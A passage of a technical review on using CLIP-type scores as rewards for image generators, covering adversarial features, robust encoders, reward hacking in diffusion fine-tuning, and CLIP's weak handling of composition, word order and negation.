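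The layers make the search more likely to reach a recognizable image first, but they don't remove the meaningless solutions. The finest layer has a value for every pixel, so the method can still represent any image that direct optimization can. The method also doesn't stop prompt words from appearing, so Fort and Whitaker subtract 0.3 or 0.6 times the score for "Optical Character Recognition" to discourage them.

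### Encoders trained on adversarial examples

Another approach is to change CLIP itself, so that its gradient favours patterns people can see. In *CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023), a search first alters each training image to lower its match with its caption. Training then adjusts the image encoder to match the altered image with the caption, while the text encoder stays fixed. The search can change an image by at most about 1/255 per value on average, the same size as in the linear example.

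Suppose a visible pattern and a hidden one distinguish cats from dogs equally well. Turning a cat into a dog takes a change of size 10 in the visible pattern, but only 0.1 in the hidden one. If a model gives both patterns the same influence on its score, the score rises 100 times as fast per unit of change in the hidden pattern, so an optimizer will change that one.

If an attacker can make changes of up to 0.2 during training, they can reverse the hidden pattern completely but alter the visible one by only 2%. The hidden pattern then no longer helps the model, so the model learns to rely on the visible one instead, and the gradient shifts toward the visible pattern too. Ilyas and colleagues prove a version of this result for a simple linear classifier.

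Ganz and Elad tested their encoder, also called CLIPAG, as the scorer for CLIPDraw, the program that draws with coloured curves. They made drawings for 100 prompts and checked whether two other CLIP models could pick the right prompt for each drawing. Random guessing would be right 1% of the time.

| Model that picks the prompt | Random crops and distortions | Drawn with CLIP | Drawn with CLIPAG |
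|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14 | No | 1% | 32% |
| ConvNeXt | No | 2% | 19% |
| ViT-H/14 | Yes | 70% | 72% |
| ConvNeXt | Yes | 31% | 52% |

Without crops and distortions, ordinary CLIP produced drawings that other CLIP models could not match to their prompts at all. The patterns that raised the score therefore seem specific to that model, and scoring the drawings with a second CLIP model would have exposed the problem. This check may work less well on images made of pixels, because curves are a limited way to draw and pixel patterns may transfer better between models.

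CLIPAG can also produce pictures by adjusting pixels directly. These pictures tend to be colourful and artistic, but they scored 42.3 on a standard measure of difference from real photos, worse than the first DALL-E's 27.5. *Text-to-Image Generation Via Energy-Based CLIP* (2024) notes that they are often unrealistic and that the method depends heavily on scoring several altered copies of each picture, which suggests that the gradient is still not very informative by itself.

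More recent encoders withstand larger changes. Croce and colleagues trained theirs against changes of up to 4/255 per value, partly with a method called FARE. FARE trains the encoder to give an altered image nearly the same embedding as the original CLIP gives the unaltered image. The new encoder therefore still works with CLIP's text encoder and could replace the original image encoder in a reward.

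On the similarity task, the FARE version of ViT-B/32 agreed with people 91.1% of the time, compared with 85.1% for ordinary CLIP. Under the attack that reduced ordinary CLIP's agreement to 0.0%, the FARE version agreed 71.8% of the time. Croce and colleagues also started from a grey image and optimized it to match a photo's embedding. With ordinary CLIP, the result was only noise, but with the robust encoder it was a recognizable version of the photo.

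Robust training usually makes CLIP worse at other tasks. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) reports that robust training reduces the range of what CLIP can represent and advises against relying on it alone. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) tries to limit this loss by training on varied web images and their captions instead of ImageNet categories. Its ViT-B/16 averages 56.1% accuracy over 14 datasets, but this falls to 33.6% under an attack that changes each pixel value by at most 1/255.

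The text encoder can also be made robust. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that this makes it easier to recover a text from its embedding, but leaves open whether an attack on the image and text at the same time would succeed.

The main uncertainty is how far this protection extends when a robust encoder is used as a reward. These encoders learned to resist small changes to real photographs, but a generator creates the whole image from scratch and can give every pixel any value.

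## Do trained image generators also find features that only the scorer sees?

Trained generators can also produce features that only the scorer detects, though less easily than a search over pixels can. A trained generator mostly produces pictures that resemble its training data, so an optimizer that adjusts only its input has fewer ways to raise the score than a pixel search, which can produce any image, including static. This protection weakens when the optimizer can also change the generator's weights, as in reward tuning.

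### Fixed generators and changing ones

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *FuseDream*, showed that even a fixed generator doesn't fully prevent exploitation of the CLIP score. They used BigGAN, which was trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories and turns a short code into a picture. They started with the code for a picture of a dog and adjusted it along the gradient of the CLIP score for "A photo of a cat". The score rose, but the picture still showed the dog, with slightly different colours.

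AugCLIP replaces a picture's CLIP score with the average score over random copies of the picture. Each copy has altered colours, a shift, a change of size or a missing patch. A hidden pattern then has to raise the score of most copies, which is much harder than fooling CLIP on a single image. Averaging also smooths the score, so tiny changes to the picture matter less. CLIP can still recognize the subject in these copies because it learned from objects in many colours and positions.

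When the same search used AugCLIP, it quickly turned the dog into a white cat. The plain CLIP score rose about as much as before, so we couldn't tell from that score alone which search had produced a cat. We could tell from the AugCLIP score, which rose much less when the search maximized only the plain score. But this is one example, and CLIPDraw still wrote words despite using similar distortions.

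In *StyleGAN-NADA*, Gal, Patashnik and colleagues (2021) changed the weights of a dog generator to make it produce cats, using only text. Training on the obvious loss, 1 − cos(image, "Cat"), added pixel-level patterns that fooled CLIP. Eventually the generator produced nearly the same image for every latent code.

Their alternative keeps a frozen copy of the original generator. Both copies receive the same code, and the loss compares the change in the image with the change in the text:

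$$L = 1 - \cos(\Delta I,\ \Delta T)$$

Here ΔI is the trained copy's image embedding minus the frozen copy's, and ΔT is the embedding of "Cat" minus that of "Dog". A generator that makes only one image scores badly, because the directions from many different dogs to one cat can't all match ΔT. To raise the score, a hidden pattern would also have to move the embeddings of an unlimited number of different images in the same direction.

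The new loss may also remove the benefit of crossing the modality gap. Chowers and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the gap is at right angles to the differences among captions. Moving an image across the gap then makes ΔI less similar to ΔT.

Gal and colleagues report that the plain loss consistently failed to produce meaningful results, although they show this with pictures and not with a count. They used it only to find which layers of the generator to train. This step freezes the weights and changes only the codes, which they say tends to keep the pictures realistic. FuseDream's dog fits that tendency because it still looked like a dog, although its score for "cat" rose misleadingly.

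CLIP can steer a diffusion model by shifting the noisy picture at each step along the gradient of its match with the caption. *GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) compared this CLIP guidance with a method that needs no scorer. Nichol and colleagues trained a CLIP on noisy pictures for the guidance because they suspected that ordinary CLIP gives poor gradients on images unlike those it was trained on.

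The other method, classifier-free guidance, uses two of the diffusion model's own noise predictions, one made with the caption c and one without it (∅):

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon(\varnothing) + s\,\big(\epsilon(c) - \epsilon(\varnothing)\big)$$

With s = 3, the prediction moves three times as far in the caption's direction as it normally would. Human evaluators judged the pictures from classifier-free guidance to be more realistic and a better match for the caption than those from CLIP guidance, but CLIP guidance could reach higher CLIP scores. Nichol and colleagues suggested that it was finding adversarial examples for the CLIP model used in the evaluation.

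The human judgments fit that explanation but don't prove it. People may have disliked the pictures because a separate, smaller network is a worse guide than the diffusion model, but that wouldn't explain why CLIP scored the pictures so highly.

### A higher score without the sunglasses

An editing experiment in *FASTER* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) shows the same mismatch in a newer system. The method edits a picture by adjusting its latent, the compressed grid of numbers that Stable Diffusion's decoder turns into an image. A small network, trained separately for each picture, makes the adjustment. The training objective rewards a higher score and penalizes large departures from the original, and it can also favour latents that are likely under the diffusion model.

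In one example, the edit was meant to add sunglasses. Optimizing the CLIP score raised it from 0.223 to 0.356, but no sunglasses appeared. A different method added visible sunglasses but raised the score only to 0.271. The failed edit raised the score nearly three times as much as the successful one.

The successful edit used what Zhou and colleagues call the Editing Term. They add noise to the picture and use Stable Diffusion 3 to make two predictions, one from a description of the original and one from a description that includes the requested change. The difference between the predictions gives the direction of the edit. This objective doesn't include the CLIP score, so the edit isn't optimized to raise it.

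One example is enough to show that this failure is possible. In this example, an optimizer working through a modern decoder raised the CLIP score far more than including the requested object did, but it didn't produce the object, so a reward based on this score would favour the wrong picture.

The two pictures don't show how often this happens, or why. Zhou and colleagues report no score from another encoder for either picture, so the gain could come from hidden patterns or from visible changes that CLIP associates with sunglasses. The penalty for changing the original may also play a role, because adding an object requires a large local change, while a faint pattern can raise the score with little penalty.

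Their larger test suggests that such failures don't account for all the gains. They edited 300 portraits to maximize the CLIP score for a requested attribute and compared FASTER with six other methods. FASTER reached an average CLIP score of 0.354, against 0.265 for the next best. It also scored best on ImageReward, a preference score built on BLIP, with −0.60 against −0.74 for the next best. However, it came second to last on HPS v2.

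ImageReward also favoured FASTER, so hidden patterns probably didn't produce the whole advantage. But the results omit the unedited portraits' scores, so they show which method did better but not how much any of them improved the pictures. People did not rate the edits.

### Is reward hacking a kind of adversarial attack?

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, argue that trained generators do find features that only the scorer sees, at least when tuning follows the reward's gradient. That gradient passes from the score through the finished picture into the diffusion model's weights. An attack on a classifier also follows a gradient, but it changes one image rather than the model that generates the images.

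Their hypothesis concerns sharpness, which is how far the reward can fall after a small change to the picture:

$$S = \text{average of}\ \Big[r(x) - \min_{\|\delta\|<\rho} r(x+\delta)\Big]$$

Here r is the reward, x is a generated picture, δ is a change to it, and ρ is the largest change allowed. If a picture's high reward depends on a delicate pattern, a small change can destroy the pattern and lower the reward, so S is large. Kim and Sim expected sharp rewards to be poor guides to human preference.

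One experiment tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPS v2 and followed its pictures through training. Sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward, both used as stand-ins for human preference. These correlations are strong, but measurements from successive stages of training aren't independent. Any two quantities that drift in opposite directions during training will be negatively correlated, whether or not one causes the other.

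Their remedy, RSA-FT, leaves the reward model unchanged and trains on an estimate of the lowest reward nearby. Suppose picture A has a reward of 32 that a small change can lower to 28, while picture B has a reward of 31 that falls only to 30.5 (invented numbers). Ordinary tuning favours A, but RSA-FT favours B. Finding the true minimum would be slow, so Kim and Sim take one step against the gradient:

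$$\delta = -\rho\,\frac{\nabla_x r}{\|\nabla_x r\|}$$

They do the same for the diffusion model's weights θ, with a small change ε that lowers the reward. Training then maximizes

$$r\big(x(\theta+\epsilon)+\delta\big)$$

so the reward has to remain high when both the weights and the finished picture change slightly for the worse. The flattening over the picture resembles AugCLIP, but it uses one estimated worst case where AugCLIP averages over random changes.

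Kim and Sim added RSA-FT to four existing tuning methods, which differ mainly in how many denoising steps the gradient passes through. The table gives the scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the HPS v2 test prompts, with and without RSA-FT. The paper prints conflicting ImageReward values for the last two methods with RSA-FT. The table uses the values from the paper's ablation study, which fit the reported gains better.

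| Tuning method | HPS v2.1 (the trained score) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 23.57 | 20.55 | −0.069 |
| DRaFT | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 | 0.126 → 0.191 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.032 → 0.528 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.794 → 0.932 |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.842 → 0.903 |

Every score rose, although DRTune's PickScore hardly changed. Scores also rose on larger generators, including SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1-dev. On Stable Diffusion 3, tuning with DRTune had lowered PickScore from 22.40 to 22.33. RSA-FT brought it back to 22.41 and also raised ImageReward.

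PickScore is a weak check here, because it and HPS v2 are both fine-tuned CLIP models. ImageReward is more independent, but it too was trained to predict human preferences. Kim and Sim also asked 17 people to compare pictures. They treat the result as supporting evidence but say the study is too small for definitive conclusions.

RSA-FT looks like a useful remedy, but these results don't show that adversarial features caused the reward hacking. Most of the runs without RSA-FT showed little sign of it. Only AlignProp raised HPS while lowering PickScore on this test, and even its ImageReward score improved.

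RSA-FT also raised the score that the generator was trained on, by seven points for AlignProp. If RSA-FT mainly blocked an exploit, that score might well have fallen. A simpler explanation is that flattening makes training work better in general. But the rise is also consistent with the adversarial explanation, since FuseDream's search on the smoother score raised the plain CLIP score too.

The ablation study doesn't settle the question. For three of the four methods, flattening over the weights alone raised HPS more than flattening over the picture alone. If hidden patterns in the picture were the whole problem, flattening over the picture should have provided most of the benefit. For DRTune, either kind alone slightly lowered PickScore, from 21.91 to 21.83, while combining them avoided the drop.

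RSA-FT seems unlikely to have helped simply by keeping the tuned model close to the original. With RSA-FT, a standard measure of the difference between the two models' pictures fell from 76 to 49 for ReFL but rose from 89 to 93 for DRTune.

A stronger test of cause would make small changes to reward-hacked pictures and to ordinary pictures with the same score. If hidden patterns explain the hacking, the hacked pictures' scores should fall more. The comparison is necessary because a worst-case change can also lower CLIP's score for an ordinary photograph.

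### Tiny differences that become large rewards

Reinforcement learning doesn't follow the scorer's gradient, so it can't assemble a hidden pattern pixel by pixel, but it can still reinforce very small differences in score. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that CLIP and HPS v2.1 give nearly the same score to different pictures made for one prompt. It shows this with examples and doesn't measure how large the spread in scores usually is.

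The small spread matters because GRPO standardizes the rewards within each group, as in the SVG experiment. Sun and colleagues give an example in which one group of four pictures has CLIP scores of 0.360, 0.370, 0.380 and 0.390, and another has 0.366, 0.367, 0.368 and 0.369. After standardization, both groups have rewards of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. A difference of 0.001 in the second group, which could easily be noise, therefore counts as much as a difference of 0.01 in the first.

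Random noise should partly cancel over many prompts, but a consistent bias won't. Suppose the scorer adds 0.001 whenever a picture has slightly stronger colours. When the pictures differ clearly in content, this hardly affects the ranking. When they are otherwise equally good, the colours decide the ranking, and standardization turns the tiny difference in score into a full-sized reward. Repeated over thousands of prompts, this could push the generator towards stronger colours, or towards any other feature that the scorer slightly favours.

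Sun and colleagues propose to stop dividing by each prompt's standard deviation and to give large leads extra weight. If Δ is a picture's score minus its group's mean, the new training signal is

$$A = \text{sign}(\Delta)\,|\Delta|^{1+\gamma}$$

where γ is above zero. The table applies this to the best picture in each group, with γ = 1 for illustration.

| Training signal | Scores 0.01 apart | Scores 0.001 apart | Ratio |
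|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized within the prompt | 1.34 | 1.34 | 1 |
| Mean subtracted only | 0.015 | 0.0015 | 10 |
| New formula, γ = 1 | 0.000225 | 0.00000225 | 100 |

The resulting numbers are tiny, so they are then divided by the standard deviation of the whole batch. This restores a workable scale without making every prompt count equally.

They compared this with DanceGRPO, an existing method that standardizes within each prompt, using a mix of CLIP and HPS v2.1 as the reward. On FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO lowered the GenEval score from 0.66 to 0.54. Counting accuracy fell from 0.74 to 0.52, and colour accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.62. The new method reached 0.67 overall, although counting accuracy still fell to 0.64.

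DanceGRPO's drop clearly shows a tuned generator getting worse at following prompts. It is weaker evidence that the generator exploited CLIP, because the HPS score improved during that run but the CLIP score barely did. On the older Stable Diffusion 1.4, however, DanceGRPO raised the GenEval score from 0.42 to 0.51, compared with 0.53 for the new method.

The new method changes both the normalization and the weight of large leads, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the damage came from standardization. On a broader test with long prompts, the method reduced the loss but didn't prevent it. FLUX.1-dev scored 69.2 before tuning, 65.7 after DanceGRPO and 68.3 after the new method. A larger lead also doesn't necessarily mean a better image. In the sunglasses example, the failed edit led by 0.085, so the new method would have strongly favoured it.

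### Telling hidden features from visible faults

People can see the faults that Sun and colleagues describe in DanceGRPO's pictures, such as exaggerated contrast and pixelated textures, and the duplicated limbs and oversaturated colours that Hong and colleagues found after tuning on HPS. An adversarial feature means nothing to a person, whereas a visible artifact is a fault that people can point to, and a style shift is a change of look that some people may like.

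All three can appear in a picture with an inflated score, and different tests detect them. The table gives the expected result of each test, though there are exceptions.

| | Score from an independently trained encoder | Small random changes to the picture | Human inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial feature | Gain mostly disappears | Gain often shrinks | Requested content is missing or no better |
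| Visible artifact | Often misses the fault | Little effect | Fault is visible |
| Style shift | May favour the same style | Little effect | Change of look is visible |

The best single test for an adversarial feature is to rescore the image with an independently trained encoder. This test revealed such features in the CLIPDraw drawings made without random distortions. But encoders trained on similar data can respond to the same adversarial features, so a higher score from both doesn't prove that the picture improved.

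Disagreement between scorers is also hard to interpret without looking at the pictures. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, trained a generator on CLIP alone and tracked three other scores. After 200 steps, the CLIP score had risen by 3.4% and HPS, a preference score, had hardly changed. After 400 steps, CLIP was up 7.3% and ICT, another measure of how well images match text, was up 6.2%, but HPS had fallen by 2.8% and HP, a second preference score, by 4.4%.

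The rise in ICT suggests that some of the improvement carried over to another scorer, so hidden patterns specific to CLIP probably don't explain all of it. The lower preference scores suggest that the pictures became less attractive. They could have gained artifacts or a new style while matching their prompts better, and only looking at them would show which.

Automatic scorers are poor substitutes for that inspection. Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one that people judged free of artifacts and one with artifacts. HPS gave the clean picture the higher score in 53% of pairs, barely better than guessing. ImageReward's rate was 68%, with ties counted as half. A second scorer can therefore give a high score to a picture with an extra arm.

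Small random changes, such as noise or a slight crop, help confirm a suspected adversarial feature. They are less informative when the optimizer trained on similar changes, because any hidden pattern that remains has already survived them. Such changes also leave visible faults and styles intact, so a stable score doesn't show that the picture is good.

People can see that the sunglasses are missing but not why the score is high, so researchers also need to rescore the image with an independent encoder. If people see no improvement and the independent score doesn't rise either, an adversarial feature is the likely explanation. If the independent score does rise, the two scorers may share a hidden feature or both respond to something visible. To test for a suspected style shift, a researcher can make the same change to an ordinary picture, such as strengthening its colours, and check whether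 the score rises.

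## Can a CLIP score tell whether a scene is put together correctly?

A CLIP score can tell whether a scene is put together correctly only to a limited extent. The score usually rises when the requested objects and colours appear in a picture, but it depends much less on which object has which colour or where each object is. A generator can therefore get nearly the full reward for a picture that contains the requested objects and colours but matches or places them incorrectly.

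### If word order made no difference

If a text encoder just added up one vector per word, "a red cube left of a blue sphere" and "a blue cube left of a red sphere" would get the same embedding, because they contain the same words. The table gives invented scores for a correct picture of each prompt.

| Picture | Score for "a red cube left of a blue sphere" | Score for "a blue cube left of a red sphere" |
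|---|---|---|
| Red cube, blue sphere | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Blue cube, red sphere | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The image encoder may distinguish the two pictures, so their scores can differ, but the same picture scores higher for both prompts. If a generator made one of each for the second prompt, GRPO's standardization would turn the gap of 0.01 into rewards of +1 and −1, and training would push the model towards the wrong picture. If the image encoder also only added up colours and shapes, the pictures would score the same, and the reward couldn't correct a swap.

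A real text encoder can give the two prompts different embeddings, but the score may still not use the difference. Write x₁ and x₂ for the embeddings of the pictures, and t₁ and t₂ for those of their prompts. Subtracting the scores of the two wrong pairings from the scores of the two right ones gives

$$M = x_1\cdot t_1 + x_2\cdot t_2 - x_1\cdot t_2 - x_2\cdot t_1 = (x_1 - x_2)\cdot(t_1 - t_2)$$

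M is zero if t₁ equals t₂. It is also zero if the difference between the pictures is at right angles to the difference between the prompts, however large the two differences are.

### Matching two pictures with two captions

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) tested real models with 400 handmade examples. Each has two photos and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "a lightbulb surrounding some plants" and "some plants surrounding a lightbulb". The model scores each photo with each caption. It passes the text test if each photo scores higher with its own caption than with the other one, and the image test if each caption scores higher with its own photo than with the other one.

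| | Text test | Image test | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.75% | 10.5% | 8.0% |
| Random scores | 25% | 25% | 16.7% |
| Same embedding for both captions | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last row follows from the rules of the test. If both captions have the same embedding, the same photo scores higher with both, so the model always fails the image test. Random scores pass a quarter of the time because they don't consistently rank one photo higher. CLIP's 10.5% is between these two results, which suggests that it often scores one photo higher whatever the caption.

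The image test is the relevant one for a reward, since a reward compares different pictures for the same prompt. In nearly nine out of ten examples, CLIP did not score the right photo higher for at least one of the two captions. When both photos came from the same series, with similar people, backgrounds and lighting, CLIP never passed the image test. That subset is small, but its photos most resemble the pictures a generator makes for one prompt.

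CLIP did best on 26 examples with short captions in which the swapped words also change part of speech, such as "presenting the watch" and "watching the present". Without those examples, it would have passed the image test only about 8% of the time.

Winoground also tests more than composition. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the examples required complex reasoning and 12.5% had unusual text. Together, these make up less than a third of the examples, so they can't explain most of CLIP's failures.

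A larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, has a similar weakness. *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (2023) compared the model's scores for texts paired with the right image and with a wrong image that shared some of the same content. The two sets of scores overlapped heavily.

### Why training doesn't require word order

*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much larger benchmark called ARO, for Attribution, Relation and Order. A bag of words is a text reduced to its words, without their order. ARO has more than 50,000 cases, each with one photo and several captions to choose from.

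The relation test uses photos cropped around two objects and swaps the objects in the caption, turning "the horse is eating the grass" into "the grass is eating the horse". The attribute test swaps the objects' properties, so a crouched cat and an open door become an open cat and a crouched door. The order tests add four scrambled versions of an ordinary caption. The table also includes NegCLIP, the paper's retrained version of CLIP.

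| Test | Guessing | CLIP | NegCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50% | 63% | 81% |
| Attributes | 50% | 62% | 71% |
| Word order, COCO captions | 20% | 46% | 86% |
| Word order, Flickr30k captions | 20% | 59% | 91% |

CLIP does better than guessing on every test, so it isn't a pure bag-of-words model. But it still picks the wrong caption in more than a third of the relation and attribute tests.

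Yuksekgonul and colleagues trace the weakness to the training task. CLIP can match an image to its caption just by recognizing the words, because the other captions in a batch nearly always contain different ones. To test this, they shuffled all the words in each COCO caption and had CLIP find the matching photo among 5,000. It ranked the right photo first for 20.5% of the shuffled captions, compared with 30.1% of the originals. They call such losses marginal, which understates CLIP's loss of about a third of its accuracy, but the remaining two thirds didn't depend on word order.

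CLIP's training rarely rewards it for attending to word order, because ordinary batches hardly ever contain both a caption and a version with its objects swapped. Suppose the three-pair batch from the first section also contained the caption "a sofa on a dog", and CLIP gave it the same cosine with the dog photo as the right caption, 0.28. The right caption's probability would fall from 0.73 to 0.42, and the photo's loss would rise from 0.31 to 0.86. Lowering the swapped caption's cosine to 0.25 would bring the loss back down to 0.35, so training on this batch would reward CLIP for attending to word order.

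To make NegCLIP, Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP ViT-B/32 on COCO photos. They gave each photo an extra, wrong caption with nouns, adjectives or phrases swapped, and added similar-looking photos to each batch.

This helped much less with positions than NegCLIP's 80% average over the 48 relations suggests. In the detailed results, NegCLIP gets only 50% on both "to the left of" and "to the right of", the same as guessing. These two relations make up 65% of the relation test cases, so NegCLIP was right in at most about 68% of all cases. Its accuracy on "behind" fell from 56% to 29%. A generator rewarded by NegCLIP would probably still get no useful signal about whether the red cube is on the left.

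The training also helps the model choose captions more than it helps it choose images. A swapped caption has no matching photo, so it is used only in the half of the loss for matching each image to a caption. Only the similar-looking photos make the other half, matching each caption to an image, harder. Those photos rarely show the same objects with their colours exchanged, yet a reward model would need to tell such images apart.

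### Captions that give away the answer

A model can reject the caption "the grass is eating the horse" without using the photo, so a high score on ARO can come from learning which sentences sound plausible. NegCLIP may have partly learned this, because the unaltered caption is always the right one in its training.

Cheng-Yu Hsieh and colleagues designed the benchmark in *SugarCrepe: Fixing hackable benchmarks for vision-language compositionality* to address this problem. Its wrong captions are fluent and make sense, so a model should have to use the image to reject them. Darina Koishigarina and colleagues report in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* that CLIP chose the right caption 80% of the time when the wrong one had a word replaced, which changes the concepts it mentions. CLIP was right only 62% of the time when the wrong caption had words swapped,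 which changes only how the concepts fit together. Guessing would give 50%.

NegCLIP scored 85% on captions with replaced words and 75% on captions with swapped words. Some of its improvement therefore carries over to captions that are harder to reject on wording alone, but it still fails a quarter of the swap tests.

### Is the information missing or just unused?

Koishigarina and colleagues looked for the cause in each encoder separately, using computer-made scenes with two objects, such as a blue cylinder and a red cube. When CLIP had to choose between the right caption and one with the colours swapped, it was right 56% of the time on simple shapes and 50% on a set of animals with varied attributes.

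They then trained linear probes to predict the colour of a named object from a single embedding. On the simple shapes, the probes were right for 96% of images and 100% of texts, even though they had not been trained on the tested combinations of colour and object. Guessing among the eight colours would be right about 12% of the time.

That baseline makes the result look stronger than it is. Koishigarina and colleagues also trained encoders to recognize only which attributes were present, not which object had them, and probes on those encoders still reached 66% for images and 85% for texts. CLIP's embeddings clearly contain more information about binding than those encoders' embeddings do, but the improvement for texts is 15 percentage points, not 88.

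A harder visual test supports the conclusion. Every picture contained green spheres and red cubes, and half also contained a single red sphere, which differed from the other objects only in how it combined their colours and shapes. A linear classifier using CLIP's image embedding detected the red sphere with more than 80% accuracy in scenes with up to 35 objects, but matching the same images with captions did no better than chance.

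If both encoders represent the binding but the score ignores it, the difference between the images and the difference between the texts must point in nearly unrelated directions. Koishigarina and colleagues tried to align them by multiplying the text embedding by a learned matrix A. The new score, which they call LABCLIP, is

$$x \cdot A\,t$$

They left both encoders unchanged and trained A with swapped captions, as in NegCLIP. Accuracy on new combinations rose from 58% to 95% for the simple shapes and from 50% to 94% for the animals. These gains also show that CLIP's text encoder doesn't just add up word vectors. If it did, a caption and its swapped version would have the same embedding, and multiplying both by A would still give identical results.

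Using LABCLIP as a reward would take little extra compute, since it adds only one matrix to CLIP. But its accuracy on SugarCrepe's swapped captions was just 74%, about the same as NegCLIP's, and it was slightly worse than CLIP at classifying single objects. On a test of spatial relations, it did no better than CLIP unless it was trained on spatial data. Koishigarina and colleagues tested it only on fixed images, so a generator tuned on this score might learn new ways to exploit it.

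*Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) argues that the problem goes beyond alignment. Even if perfect encoders could put every image and text at the best available point, it concludes, no arrangement would correctly represent objects, attributes, positions and negation all at once. This can be true even though LABCLIP works well on two-object scenes, because a space that can't meet every requirement may still handle a limited set of cases.

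*When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP-type models, including a large SigLIP, also have trouble with negation and barely distinguish "a dog on the grass" from "a dog not on the grass". It attributes this partly to bag-of-words behaviour and partly to the rarity of negated captions on the web. A reward with this weakness could score a picture higher for containing an object that the prompt excludes. The paper also reports that some models fine-tuned on artificial negated captions begin to associate texts with unrelated images, so training on altered captions can also harm a model.

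### Better composition with almost the same CLIP score

If CLIP scores depend little on composition, a generator could get much better at composition without much change in its score. Results from Wang and colleagues seem to show this. Tuning SD3.5-Medium on GenEval, whose object-detector checks also cover colours, counts and positions, raised its GenEval score from 0.666 to 0.946. Its CLIPScore, which they divide by 30, rose only from 1.000 to 1.020.

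If the undivided score is 100 times the cosine, the average cosine rose by about 0.006. But Wang and colleagues computed GenEval on 8,848 pictures and CLIPScore on a separate selection of 750, only a third of which came from GenEval prompts. If the whole rise came from that third, the average cosine of those pictures would have risen by 0.018. If it came only from the roughly 28% of them that tuning corrected, each corrected picture would have gained about 0.06, more than half the useful range of CLIP scores.

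We therefore can't tell from the two averages whether the CLIP score responds substantially to better composition or hardly at all. GenEval also counts missing objects as errors, which CLIP detects fairly well. A clearer test would compare the CLIP scores of correct and incorrect pictures for the same prompt, as Winoground does with photos.

### A CLIP-type reward that improved composition

The SVG experiment is the best evidence that a CLIP score reflects composition at least partly. Chen and colleagues tested composition with 3,200 prompts and had a vision-language model judge the drawings. Training raised Qwen-2.5-7B's overall score from 8.8 to 60.8 out of 100.

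Their method allows for a second reward, based on how similar the drawing is to a reference image. But they used only SigLIP's text-image score for the final results, because adding an image encoder made little difference. A separate model answered 59.6% of questions about the drawings correctly with the SigLIP reward alone, and between 59.4% and 59.7% with the image-similarity reward added, depending on the encoder. These comparisons show that the contrastive reward was enough, but they don't show what it taught the model about arrangement, because they didn't measure composition and every version included a text-image score.

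The judge's scoring rules make the composition result harder to interpret. For attributes, the judge gave a drawing 100 if the objects were recognizable and had the right properties, 50 if they were recognizable but had wrong or unclear properties, 30 if only the properties seemed right, and 0 otherwise. A model that drew every object clearly but always swapped the colours would score 50. For relations, the judge gave 50 to unclear objects in the right relation and 30 to clear objects in the wrong relation.

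These rules limit how many drawings can have been fully correct. The lower limit in the table assumes that all the other drawings got 50, and the upper limit assumes that they all got 0.

| Type of prompt | Score before training | Score after training | Possible share fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 7.1 | 84.3 | 69% to 84% |
| Shapes | 10.0 | 71.3 | 43% to 71% |
| Textures | 1.7 | 46.0 | 0% to 46% |
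| Positions in two dimensions | 5.2 | 55.7 | 11% to 56% |
| Positions in depth | 5.8 | 53.9 | 8% to 54% |
| Implied relations, such as "wear" | 8.1 | 61.7 | 23% to 62% |

The model clearly learned to give objects the requested colours, but the evidence that it learned relations is much weaker. A model that drew every object clearly and got half the relations right by chance would score 65, more than the trained model scored on any type of relation. Much of the rise from 8.8 could therefore come from drawing recognizable objects, which the untrained model rarely did.

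Chen and colleagues also ran a check without a vision model. A program read the SVG code for two coloured shapes and tested whether they were arranged as requested. The share of drawings that passed rose from 41.3% to 72.2% after training. For "left of" and "right of", it rose from 63% to 100%. For "above", it rose from 9% to 55%, but when the shapes were not supposed to overlap, only 14% of the trained model's drawings passed.

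The perfect result for left and right is surprising because CLIP was at chance on these relations in ARO. Chen and colleagues used SigLIP, which ARO did not test and which may be better at them. The language model may also have already known that a smaller horizontal coordinate puts a shape further left. In that case, training with the reward only had to make it draw both shapes reliably. The standard instruction-tuned version of Qwen passed 58.7% of the checks without any training on pictures, so at least some of this ability doesn't require an image reward.

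A reward for the presence of concepts could also explain why the trained model increasingly added details that nobody requested, such as sprinkles on a cake or a surfer in a beach scene. If the scorer mainly responds to concepts associated with the prompt, a surfer could raise the score of a beach scene even if the prompt didn't ask for one. Chen and colleagues, however, see these details as making the scenes more natural and complete. The model's score for drawing the right number of each object peaked at 64.2 around step 360 and fell to 57.6 by step 750. Extra objects may have contributed to the drop, though the scores also varied between checkpoints for other reasons.

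The generator's initial drawing ability may explain why CLIP-based rewards help composition in some experiments and harm it in others. Qwen's first drawings were mostly unrecognizable, so a scorer that detects the right objects could help it improve a lot. FLUX.1-dev could already draw the objects when Sun and colleagues tuned it with DanceGRPO on CLIP and HPS, and its GenEval score fell. Once most pictures contain the right objects, the remaining differences in score may depend more on style or noise than on composition.

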